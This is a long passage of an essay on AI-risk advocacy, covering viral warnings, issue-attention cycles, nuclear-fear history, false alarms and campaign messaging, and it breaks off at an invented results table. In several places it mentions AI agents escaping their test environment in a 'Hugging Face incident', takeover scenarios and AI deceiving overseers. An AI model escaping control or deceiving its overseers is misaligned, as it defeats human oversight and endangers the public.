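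OpenAI's agents had also recently escaped in the Hugging Face incident, which Forlini thinks gave people something tangible to fear. But most of Engagious's focus-group participants had not heard of the incident, so it may have mattered more to the journalists and researchers who first shared the post than to the millions who saw it later.

A third possibility is that Coxon benefited from anger about data centres. Lichtenberg cites tracking by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup, which all found that opinion shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. In the first quarter of the year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Sharma posted just as opinion was shifting, whereas Coxon posted after months of protests, when even governors who had welcomed the industry were trying to restrict it.

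The July open letter is a useful test of these explanations. Its signatories, who included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote it after the OpenAI agents had escaped and when most of the public already opposed data centres. Yet according to Lichtenberg, it prompted nothing like the immediate, bipartisan political response that followed Coxon's post. Within about 48 hours of that post, Republican Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence.

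Insider support, a real incident and public anger were therefore not enough by themselves, though Coxon might have needed all three. The letter called for tools to support "deliberately pacing" AI development. Coxon accused two companies of "gambling with our lives" and toured television studios the same day. He had also given up his Anthropic shares, so he had less to gain from the attention.

The remaining difference could be mostly luck. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a belief that seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, which leads more people to repeat it. As Lichtenberg points out, the belief can be true or false. In a related process, the information cascade, people set aside their own judgement and copy others because so many have already taken a position. A small accident, such as which account shares a post first, can start either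 kind.

A simple calculation shows how much difference a small advantage can make. Suppose a post starts with 500,000 views and each view leads on average to r further views:

total views = 500,000 ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the post reaches 1 million views, as Sharma's did in two days. If r is 0.92, it reaches 6.25 million, about the same as Leike's. If r is 0.997, it reaches 167 million, slightly more than the latest count for Coxon's. People pass the post on only about 8% more readily in the last case than in the second. On this model, a slight increase in the public's receptiveness between 2024 and 2026 could have produced 27 times as many views, so the higher count doesn't show that the public had become 27 times more worried.

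Earlier warnings may have provided some of that advantage. Lichtenberg describes the Overton window, the range of opinions a politician can safely express, shifting as people repeat a fringe idea until it sounds sensible. If that happened, the warnings of 2023 and 2024 were still wearing in when they seemed forgotten. The order of events fits this account, but it would also fit a post that succeeded through unusual luck.

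### Fear, boredom and new listeners

Critics complained that Coxon had frightened the public without suggesting anything it could do. Forlini points out that Coxon proposed no law, named no project to shut down and offered no documents showing what the companies had done wrong. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that this would lead to terrible policy. Others did suggest an action, telling people to call their legislators.

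Coxon did urge AI researchers to consider calling for different conditions. In Witte's terms, his post gave a researcher at Anthropic a way to act on the threat, but offered a schoolteacher none. Several of Coxon's former colleagues did speak out, which Forlini counts in his favour. She thinks the post was worthwhile but would have achieved more if it had been specific.

Most people already support general measures to slow AI development or make it safer. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development. The post's readers may therefore have needed a next step more than a policy to support.

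Others were bored. The same month, M. F. Robbins published an essay called *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*. Berlyne's theory would predict some tedium by now among people who have followed the debate since 2023.

People who follow AI closely can be bored by warnings even while interest elsewhere is at a record high. Forlini, who covers AI every day, called Coxon's warning "another day, another doomsday AI post", but it was the first such warning to reach her group chat with reporters who don't cover technology. If many of the post's readers were also new to the subject, its popularity is good evidence that the warning can still find an audience, but poor evidence that people who have already heard it many times will listen again.

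## How can concern stay credible when the catastrophe has not happened?

The interest Jacob Coxon's post aroused may not last. Public attention to a danger usually fades within a few years, although concern can persist for decades without a catastrophe. False alarms can reduce trust in warnings, but studies differ on how much. Warnings of extinction also have the problem that nobody would be left to confirm them.

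### How long public alarm lasts

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that Americans rarely attend to a domestic problem for long, even if it remains largely unsolved. The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces his account of five stages, which might apply to AI like this:

| Stage | What happens | A possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-problem | Some experts are alarmed, but the public is not. | Researchers discuss superintelligence in books and seminars. |
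| Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm | Dramatic events alarm the public, which expects a quick solution. | A resignation post spreads, and politicians call for a treaty. |
| Realising the cost | People learn that a solution would take benefits away from millions. | Voters hear that slower AI would mean less investment and weaker chatbots. |
| Gradual decline | Interest fades, and a newer problem takes over. | Listeners change the station. |
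| Post-problem | Interest returns only now and then, but new institutions remain. | A government laboratory goes on testing AI systems after the reporters have left. |

Downs thought interest declines because some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, and others get bored. He expected most people to feel some mixture of these. Later researchers would call the three reactions low efficacy, defensive avoidance and tedium.

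He thought only some problems go through the cycle, usually those that harm only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting or no longer are. AI fits the second condition well because its makers and users benefit from it, but it fits the third poorly because new products and incidents keep it in the news. Attention to AI may therefore last longer than attention to a problem like poor public transport.

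Downs relied on his impressions, so *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the cycle in data. It counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In areas that peaked early enough to compare, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, which supports Downs's claim that a burst of interest has a lasting effect. The figure is rough, partly because it includes education, which the paper's own table shows peaking in the last decade covered.

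Peters and Hogwood also compared this activity with answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. Public interest and government activity peaked in the same decade in seven of 12 policy areas, and government activity peaked a decade later in another four. If AI follows this pattern, public alarm may only need to last long enough for a government to set up an institution that will continue after the alarm fades.

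### Does a new worry push out an old one?

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new danger makes them less worried about the old ones. If the hypothesis is correct, a war or a recession could reduce concern about AI no matter how good the warnings were.

The main evidence for the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis comes from the 2008 recession. Two studies found that the recession displaced concern about climate change, and that people began to doubt the problem was real or serious. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, cite this work but found little sign of the same effect during the pandemic. They surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown. They used four measures of how serious people thought climate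 change was, and three did not change significantly. The fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale (d = 0.09). People became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real.

Attention changed much more than worry did during the pandemic. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same difference in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid, they paid less to climate change but did not worry about it less. People may have a limited amount of attention but not a limited amount of worry.

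Denise, who has stopped listening but is still concerned, would fit this pattern. But AI is a newer worry than climate change. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry in the decade after the recession. Like concern about climate change in 2008, concern about AI may be less settled, and a severe recession could still displace it.

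Settled concern may also be hard to increase. Evensen and colleagues asked people whether they had heard about six climate stories, including the school strikes and the Australian wildfires. They found no significant relationship between having heard about any of these stories and changes in how serious people thought climate change was.

### The waves of nuclear fear

Warnings about nuclear war are probably the closest precedent for warnings about AI. A nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity, no individual can prevent one, and campaigners have been warning about the danger since 1945.

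Early fear of atomic war rose and fell with international crises. Two months after the Second World War, 53% of Americans thought their country could develop a way to protect itself from atomic bombs, according to Lyons's *Facing Fear in America*. John Mueller's *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* reports that expectations of another world war rose with the start of the Cold War, the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and the Communist victory in China. By 1951, half of Americans said they would feel unsafe where they lived in an atomic war, while 42% said they would feel safe, according to Gallup's *Atomic Anxiety*. Activism had already faded by then. Negotiations over international control had failed, and many Americans had come to see their country's bombs as protection against the Soviet Union.

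Fear returned on a larger scale in 1954, when American hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes what followed. Radioactive strontium appeared in milk, and the government distributed 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16%, and war soon vanished from the list. The Student Peace Union, which had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, disbanded in 1964 after only 25 turned up.

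The turning point was the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground. The arms race continued, and the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, but they were now underground, so people no longer saw mushroom clouds or worried about fallout in their milk. Boyer also attributes the decline in concern to publicity for nuclear power, which countered the image of the bomb with cheap electricity and medical advances, and to military strategy that only specialists could follow. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning. Others turned to the Vietnam War, which seemed more urgent because it "was not hypothetical", as the Wisconsin Historical Society's *Living Under a Mushroom Cloud* puts it.

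The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton instead thought people deadened their feelings because they could not bear the prospect of annihilation. Boyer finds this "psychic numbing" plausible but incomplete, because it cannot explain why Americans were terrified in 1962 and silent a few years later. He also grants that some of the relief was reasonable. The arsenals were growing, but the superpowers were getting on better and seemed less likely to use them.

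Nuclear fear rose again in the early 1980s. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly surveys. About 70% of Americans rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. On average, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of such a war in their lifetimes at one in three. Yet most people seldom worried about it, and most did nothing.

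In November 1983, the television film *The Day After* showed Americans the aftermath of a nuclear attack. For several weeks, people thought more about nuclear war whether or not they had watched the film, probably because the media discussed it so much. Dozens of studies found no measurable effect on people's policy preferences, but 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, and according to Fiske such support had been steady since 1945. Activists' attitudes were only somewhat more extreme than other people's, but activists stood out because they thought about nuclear war often and believed citizens could help to prevent it.

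The fear of the 1980s faded as US-Soviet relations improved, the two countries agreed in 1987 to scrap their medium-range missiles, and the Cold War ended. This wave of fear and the one before it seem to have ended because the danger appeared to recede, not because the public decided the campaigners had been wrong. In 1963, a partial remedy was enough to create that impression. An AI law that required some testing but left the main danger in place could also lead people to relax.

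### What false alarms do to trust

The cry-wolf effect is the loss of trust in warnings after earlier ones were not followed by the predicted harm. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz reported his laboratory studies of it in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, cancelled the shock, and later threatened them again. Measures such as heart rate showed that the second threat frightened them less.

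Tornado warnings provide better evidence about action than laboratory shock experiments, because people have to decide whether to take shelter, while a volunteer can do little about a shock except wait for it. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the rate varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, allowing for differences such as the storms' strength. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more.

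Casualty records do not show whether people ignored the warnings, and surveys of how people responded have produced conflicting results. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people were less likely to take protective action in counties with more false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such relationship in surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, who overestimated the warnings' accuracy. If anything, people were more likely to take shelter if they believed false alarms were common. Dow and Cutter (1998) studied two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in the same summer but came ashore further north. They found that the first false alarm played little part in residents' decisions about whether to evacuate for the second hurricane.

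In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. When the advice included many false alarms, they trusted and followed it less and made worse decisions. A modest reduction in false alarms made little difference. Telling people the probability of freezing temperatures improved their decisions.

False alarms probably do some damage to credibility, but people tolerate a surprising number of false tornado warnings when taking shelter is easy and they know that tornadoes are real. Slowing AI development would be a far greater sacrifice than spending an hour in a basement, so listeners may be less forgiving if the danger does not appear.

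### When nobody could confirm the warning

A tornado warning expires within an hour or so, and everyone can see whether it was right. Someone who hears hundreds of them can learn roughly how often they come true. Warnings of human extinction can never build up such a record. If researchers on 100 planets issued the same warning and it was correct on 50 of them, nobody would be left on those 50. Everyone alive on the other 50 would have seen the warning fail, and might conclude that such warnings are worthless.

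Breznitz's result probably applies to AI warnings too, because fear can fade even when the danger has not. The tornado studies are a poorer guide, since they concern a familiar harm with frequent feedback. But most accounts of an AI takeover include smaller, survivable events that people can check for, such as a system escaping its test environment or deceiving its overseers. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, *Wired* asked Coxon why his warning had drawn attention when similar ones had not, and he called it "basically a question of timing" and pointed to the recent escapes.

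An AI escape that does no serious harm can reassure people or alarm them. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took fewer precautions against disasters such as hurricanes when a near miss looked like a disaster avoided, and more when it looked like a disaster that almost happened. Someone could describe the same AI incident as "the AI got out and nothing happened" or "the AI got out and only luck prevented a disaster".

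Successful prevention can also make a warning look false. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that could not handle the new date. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. If an AI treaty worked, people might likewise dismiss the danger its campaigners had warned about.

### Would ten quiet years refute a 10% forecast?

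According to Ball, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable". If the true figure is exactly 10%, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving to 2036, so a quiet decade is the likely outcome even if the forecast is right.

It would still be slight evidence against the forecast. Suppose Denise hears a campaigner put the chance of catastrophe at p per decade and a sceptic put it at 0.1%, and she thinks each is equally likely to be right. After a quiet decade, the probability she should give to the campaigner being right is:

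(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + 0.999)

| Campaigner's forecast for the decade | Chance of a quiet decade if the campaigner is right | Denise's confidence in the campaigner afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 47% |
| 25% | 75% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |

Suppose a listener starts out 50% confident in a campaigner's forecast, and the alternative is that there is no risk. If the campaigner gave a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, ten years without one should barely lower her confidence. If the campaigner said 90%, she should lose most of it. With a forecast of 10% per decade, it would take about 210 years without a catastrophe for her confidence to fall to 10%.

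The calculation is based only on whether the catastrophe happened. If AI had also stopped improving, or if its developers had learned to control it reliably, Denise would have much better reasons to relax. Some philosophers also object to treating survival as ordinary evidence, because nobody could have observed the alternative. If they are right, the quiet decade should reassure her even less.

Few listeners will do this arithmetic. Baron and Hershey (1988) found that people judged the same decision, such as a surgeon's choice to operate, more harshly when it turned out badly, even when they knew everything the surgeon had known. People judge forecasters similarly. In 2016 the website FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning the presidency, and many people took his victory as proof that the forecast was wrong, although events with a 29% chance happen almost three times in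 ten.

People also forget the qualifications. Coxon wrote that AI developers believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In 2031, people may remember him as saying that AI would kill everyone by 2030. A date in a title is even easier to misremember. Coxon admires *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone around 2030. Some readers will presumably declare the scenario refuted as soon as 2027 ends.

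A forecast can get a reputation for failure before its date arrives. The standard scenario in *The Limits to Growth* (1972) puts collapse in the 21st century, yet the book is often cited as a doomsday prediction that did not come true.

### Will the warnings of 2023 look foolish?

In 2023, a researcher who takes the danger seriously argued in an online forum that the campaign might have succeeded too soon. The researcher thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, and expected that by 2028 people would have seen many benefits and some lesser harms. The alarm of 2023 would then look silly just as the real danger was beginning. The researcher wanted campaigners to say clearly that the catastrophe might be decades away and that the work had to start early anyway.

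Some readers replied that AI would keep doing impressive and disturbing things, so nobody would think the danger had passed. Another answered that useful products would make AI seem harmless. One reply in a similar discussion was that climate and anti-nuclear campaigners had kept their credibility for decades, even though the worst outcomes they warned of had not happened.

More than three years later, the evidence so far favors the optimists, since public concern about AI is at least as high as it was in 2023. But the test they were discussing begins in 2028, and the nuclear example is weaker than it looks. People stopped talking about nuclear war for most of the 15 years after 1963, partly because of enthusiasm for nuclear power as a source of cheap electricity. Useful AI products, such as chatbots that help with homework, could reduce discussion of AI risk in the same way.

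The climate example is stronger, but climate scientists had the advantage of making forecasts that other people could check long before any catastrophe. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) examined 17 projections of global temperature from models published since 1970. Ten matched observed temperatures, and 14 did once the researchers corrected for actual greenhouse gas emissions. AI campaigners could try to build a similar record by predicting what systems will be able to do and how they will misbehave. Accurate predictions would show that the campaigners understand the technology, but not that it will kill everyone.

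### Is the warning a sales pitch?

Some critics doubt the motives behind the warnings more than the predicted dates. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. AI companies need investors to believe that they are building the most powerful technology in history, and warning that it could end civilisation makes it sound that powerful. He writes that an AI capable of such destruction should also be able to handle office tasks such as email. He notes that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment came after the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.

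In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that talk of extinction is a way to avoid regulation. In 1953, tobacco executives facing evidence that smoking was harmful agreed to call for more research. He argues that AI executives use a new tactic, directing attention to future dangers instead of present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. None of the executives who called for a moratorium in 2023 observed it. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning and then praised the industry's voluntary rules. Months later, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

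These events fit Kayser-Bril's account, but ordinary lobbying could also explain them, and he doubts that the executives agreed on the strategy in secret. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of such distraction among individuals, but they did not test regulators. Kayser-Bril also notes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He takes this as a sign of how unusual the AI industry's strategy is, but it could equally suggest that frightening people is a poor way to sell a product.

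Ball complains that the industry has set the terms of the debate. Journalists assume that the people who build AI must know best, and executives encourage this by presenting themselves as geniuses whose creations ordinary people cannot understand. That is a fair criticism of much of the coverage. However, the companies did not invent the extinction story, though they may have profited from it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Ball also mentions, came out in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded.

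The advertising theory also does not easily explain why people speak out when they lose money by doing so. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Coxon's case is less dramatic. He gave up a lucrative job and the shares he would have earned by staying. According to Gizmodo, he had been at Anthropic for only a few months, so his shares had not vested and he would not profit if his warning raised the company's value. He may still benefit, since he has talked of becoming an independent commentator.

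Sacrifices like these are evidence that the speaker is sincere, and may also make him or her more persuasive. In an experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), a convicted criminal was much more persuasive when he argued for stronger courts, against his own interest, than for weaker ones. Listeners who think an AI executive is confessing to a danger may find him credible for the same reason, but those who think he is advertising will not. Sincerity doesn't make a speaker right, though, since a researcher can give up a fortune over a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

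### How much does trust in the messenger matter?

In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies (45% had none at all and 29% had "not so much"). Another 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot.

In the same poll, 74% of Americans distrusted the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about AI's threat to human survival, so at least 47% must have held both views. These people distrust the leaders but are concerned about a danger that several of those leaders describe. Distrust may increase concern, since a person who thinks the developers are reckless has more reason to fear what they build. The poll did not measure trust in academics or in researchers who resign.

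Research on persuasion suggests that a speaker's credibility matters most to newcomers. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, pooled 53 sets of results from experiments that gave people the same message from a more or a less credible source. The more credible source was more persuasive straight away (d = 0.35), but the advantage had shrunk to 0.21 by a second test, typically about two weeks later. It depended heavily on what people already thought and knew:

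| Audience | Advantage at once | Advantage later |
|---|---|---|
| No existing opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No existing opinion, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Existing opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Existing opinion, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

One of the oldest experiments in the analysis, by Hovland and Weiss (1951), used an argument about whether atomic submarines were feasible. Some people read it attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others read it attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Oppenheimer's advantage fell from 0.83 at first to 0.17 four weeks later, partly because people who had read the *Pravda* version became more willing to believe it.

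If AI warnings work the same way, much of the advantage of a Nobel laureate's name will fade within weeks. Listeners would at first be less persuaded by a warning from an executive they distrust, but some may later remember the warning and forget who gave it.

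## How should a campaign repeat, vary and frame its warnings?

A campaign should probably space out its warnings, bring new evidence each time and ask people to do something within their power. Few advocates would object to that, but they disagree about whether to mention extinction at once, after talking about jobs, or after describing a recent incident. They disagree partly because they have different audiences in mind. A legislator who gives a campaigner half an hour can follow an argument that a stranger scrolling past will not.

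### Saying the whole danger plainly

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that people who worry about AI should say what they believe "loudly and often". He thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who sounds ashamed of expecting extinction makes the idea seem shameful. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which his companions suggested only that AI might help Iranians with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, starting in as little as three years.

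His other evidence is how people responded to advance copies of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and his co-author asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is a good result for a book with such a title, but the sample is very small. Most elected officials, whose public support a law needs, declined to comment, even though some praised the book in private.

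Critics of plain speaking can point to SB 1047, a California bill that, as Soares describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who helped write it concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He admits the veto fits both explanations. The friend was later surprised by the book's endorsements, but pointed out that plain speaking might work in 2025 even if it would not have worked in 2023. If so, the earlier, milder warnings may have prepared audiences for the blunter ones.

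A blunt message can still leave the listener free to disagree. Soares suggests asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates don't, which could easily provoke reactance. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* objects to phrases such as "we can all agree" because the speaker is assuming the listener's consent.

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has tried speaking plainly to legislators. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes showing the group's campaign statement to several British MPs and staffers, who all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement.

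The word evidently did not put all of them off, but it may not have persuaded them either. The statement notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, says that superintelligent systems would compromise security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. A parliamentarian could therefore sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely.

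ControlAI's campaign has recruited quickly. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment co-written by lgonza, counts 125 signatories in 16 months, or about 94 a year. The assessment comes from a group that collaborates with ControlAI. Zero Hour, a British climate campaign, recruited about 45 a year, but it asked parliamentarians to back a particular bill. About half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after meeting ControlAI. Politicians who accept a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who refuse, and ControlAI did not test a milder briefing on a comparison group.

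Signatures have not yet led to a law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham in September to back MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban, and that the government said it was not the right approach. In Canada, Ishual reports briefing more than 135 legislators for ControlAI since July 2025 (*You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, 2026). More than 40 Canadian parliamentarians now publicly support ControlAI's statement.

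### Starting with jobs and children

In a paper for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, Trippenbach and colleagues would start with the harms people find most compelling. They expect worry about jobs and children to make AI a bigger political issue, which would create "policy demand" for laws that also reduce the larger risks. They do not think a campaign has to mobilise everyone, and would begin with two groups that looked receptive in their five-country survey, which they call Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians.

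PauseAI's 2026 campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", uses worries about employment to start a conversation about catastrophe. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes report that the French chapter generated an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers, held demonstrations in three cities and recruited six partner organisations. Fournes runs PauseAI, and the post asks for donations.

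Those figures don't show whether anyone who came because of jobs went on to worry about extinction. Da Rui and Fournes say this did happen at the London march in February, which PauseAI organised with groups concerned about present harms. At the assembly afterwards, people who had come because of those harms supported a pause. But an Australian organiser who commented on the post estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

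After about a year at PauseAI, one campaigner gave up on recruiting people for any reason and letting them come to worry about extinction later, as some people become vegan for the environment and then start to care about animals. The organisers of an 80,000-member Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material and got no response. Campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The episode shows that a shared opponent is not enough to recruit people, although artists who object to image generators are a poor guide to how parents or call-centre workers would respond.

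In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares makes the more basic objection that different dangers need different remedies. A law that pays for retraining or keeps children away from chatbots would leave companies free to build superintelligence. He also thinks there may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to the risk of extinction. The decline of nuclear protest after the 1963 test ban supports his first point. A campaign that starts with jobs would therefore need a demand that also addresses loss of control, such as limits on training the most powerful systems.

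### From an incident to a bill

Campaigners can also start with what AI already does, describe a real incident, and then explain what a more capable system might do and which law could prevent it. PauseAI's *Core messaging and talking points* tells spokespeople not to open with science fiction. It advises them to mention AI that writes emails or replaces customer service staff, then say that companies are building far more powerful systems. The Engagious focus groups suggest that describing an incident makes warnings about more capable systems more plausible, at least to conservatives.

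Legislators also respond to incidents. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes a letter in which Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and called the company's conduct "reckless".

The weak point of this warning is that a hacked company is far from mass death, so the campaigner has to explain how one could lead to the other. The known facts may also change. If investigators later find that a human made the crucial mistake, people may discount the next incident she mentions. It would be safer to describe the limits of the damage from the start.

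A warning that names a law gives people a reason to think that acting could help. Johanna Roniger's Oxford experiment, described in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, suggests that this belief may matter more than fear in winning support for regulation. Critics complained that Jacob Coxon's post left the public with nothing to do, but *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published the same day, described bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligent AI. Anyone sharing the post could have added a link to one of those bills.

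Promoting a bill can also do harm. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) lists several proposals before Congress, most far more modest than a ban, and warns that some of the smaller ones could increase the danger. For example, some draft rules for licensing independent evaluators might exclude organisations that already test AI systems. A campaign that asks 10,000 people to support a bill therefore has to read it and tell them if later amendments spoil it.

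### Finding new listeners

*The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy* calls for advocates to address ordinary people. It was posted on LessWrong, a forum where many readers already know the arguments, and its readers disagreed about what ordinary people want to hear. One thought the best message would attack the desire to play God. Another replied that loud moralisers are not typical of the public either, and offered "It's going to take your job, personally" for comparison.

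PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* similarly advises campaigners not to spend too much time on "AI geeks", who probably know the arguments already, or any time on committed opponents. Its main aim for existing followers is to get them to act. Newcomers changed their estimates most at the Harvard talk, which gives some support for concentrating on them.

However, supporters are also the people most able to bring in newcomers. Da Rui and Fournes cite Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in knowing other participants and having more experience of organising. A campaign that ignored its supporters would lose the chance to recruit through their friendships. Instead of sending them more arguments, it could ask each of them to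 bring someone to a meeting. Their friends will often be much like them, so the campaign would still need other ways to reach people outside their circles.

### What do letters to legislators achieve?

ControlAI (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British legislators in a little over a year, or about five messages each. PauseAI's first coordinated campaign produced thousands of emails in 14 countries. These figures show that people will write when writing is easy, but they don't cover what the legislators did next.

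lgonza gives a rare estimate of the results. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, which directly led to about five to ten signatures on its statement. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, while briefings succeeded about half the time. But emails may also help indirectly. García Martínez thinks they made the issue more prominent to MPs, so some of the successful briefings may have depended on them.

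da Rui and Fournes argue that legislators read mass emails as a count of voters who care and pay little attention to the prose. They tell of a member of the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with PauseAI at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. There is a hopeful precedent in Friends of the Earth's climate campaign of 2005, for which around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. Some 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, and the Climate Change Act became law three and a half years after the launch. Signing such a motion costs an MP very little, though, and most MPs already accepted that climate change was a problem.

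### A twelve-week example

Suppose a British campaign supports a bill that would let the government shut down an AI system in an emergency. Sobel proposed such a power in March 2026, as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The campaign has 6,000 newcomers on its mailing list, who signed a petition about children and chatbots and agreed to receive emails about AI. It also has 1,500 supporters who already accept that AI could cause a catastrophe.

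| Week | Newcomers | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call-centre worker describes losing her job to AI. The email ends by saying that the campaign's main fear is that humans will lose control of AI and that it could kill everyone. | The organiser reports what last year's letters achieved, including how many MPs never replied. |
| 3 | A father describes his son's attachment to a chatbot. | No message |
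| 5 | A security engineer explains the Hugging Face incident and the limits of the damage. | The engineer gives a more technical account, and the campaign asks readers to discuss it with one friend. |
| 7 | A researcher explains how a more capable system could kill people, gives her own estimate of the chance, links to a critic and says what the bill would do. | No message |
| 9 | A local doctor explains why she supports the bill and asks readers to email their MP, who is undecided. | The campaign asks readers to visit the MP and bring the friend. |
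| 11 | The organiser reports the MP's reply. | The organiser reports what the visitors learned and which objections they could not answer. |

Newcomers receive six messages, two weeks apart, each from a different person. Every message includes the same sentence about the campaign's aim, so that the aim becomes familiar while the rest of the message changes. Supporters receive four messages, and only the one in week 5 has new evidence of danger.

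To test whether six messages are too many, the campaign randomly divides the newcomers into three groups of 2,000. The first receives only the messages from weeks 1 and 9, the second receives all six, and the third receives a message every week. In week 9, all three get the same request to email their MP. *Beyond the Send*, by FiscalNote, which sells software for contacting legislators, gives a reason to doubt the weekly schedule. FiscalNote's users sent 15% more emails in the latest year, and the company found that more messages "are not earning more attention".

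These are invented results:

| | Two messages | Six messages | Twelve messages |
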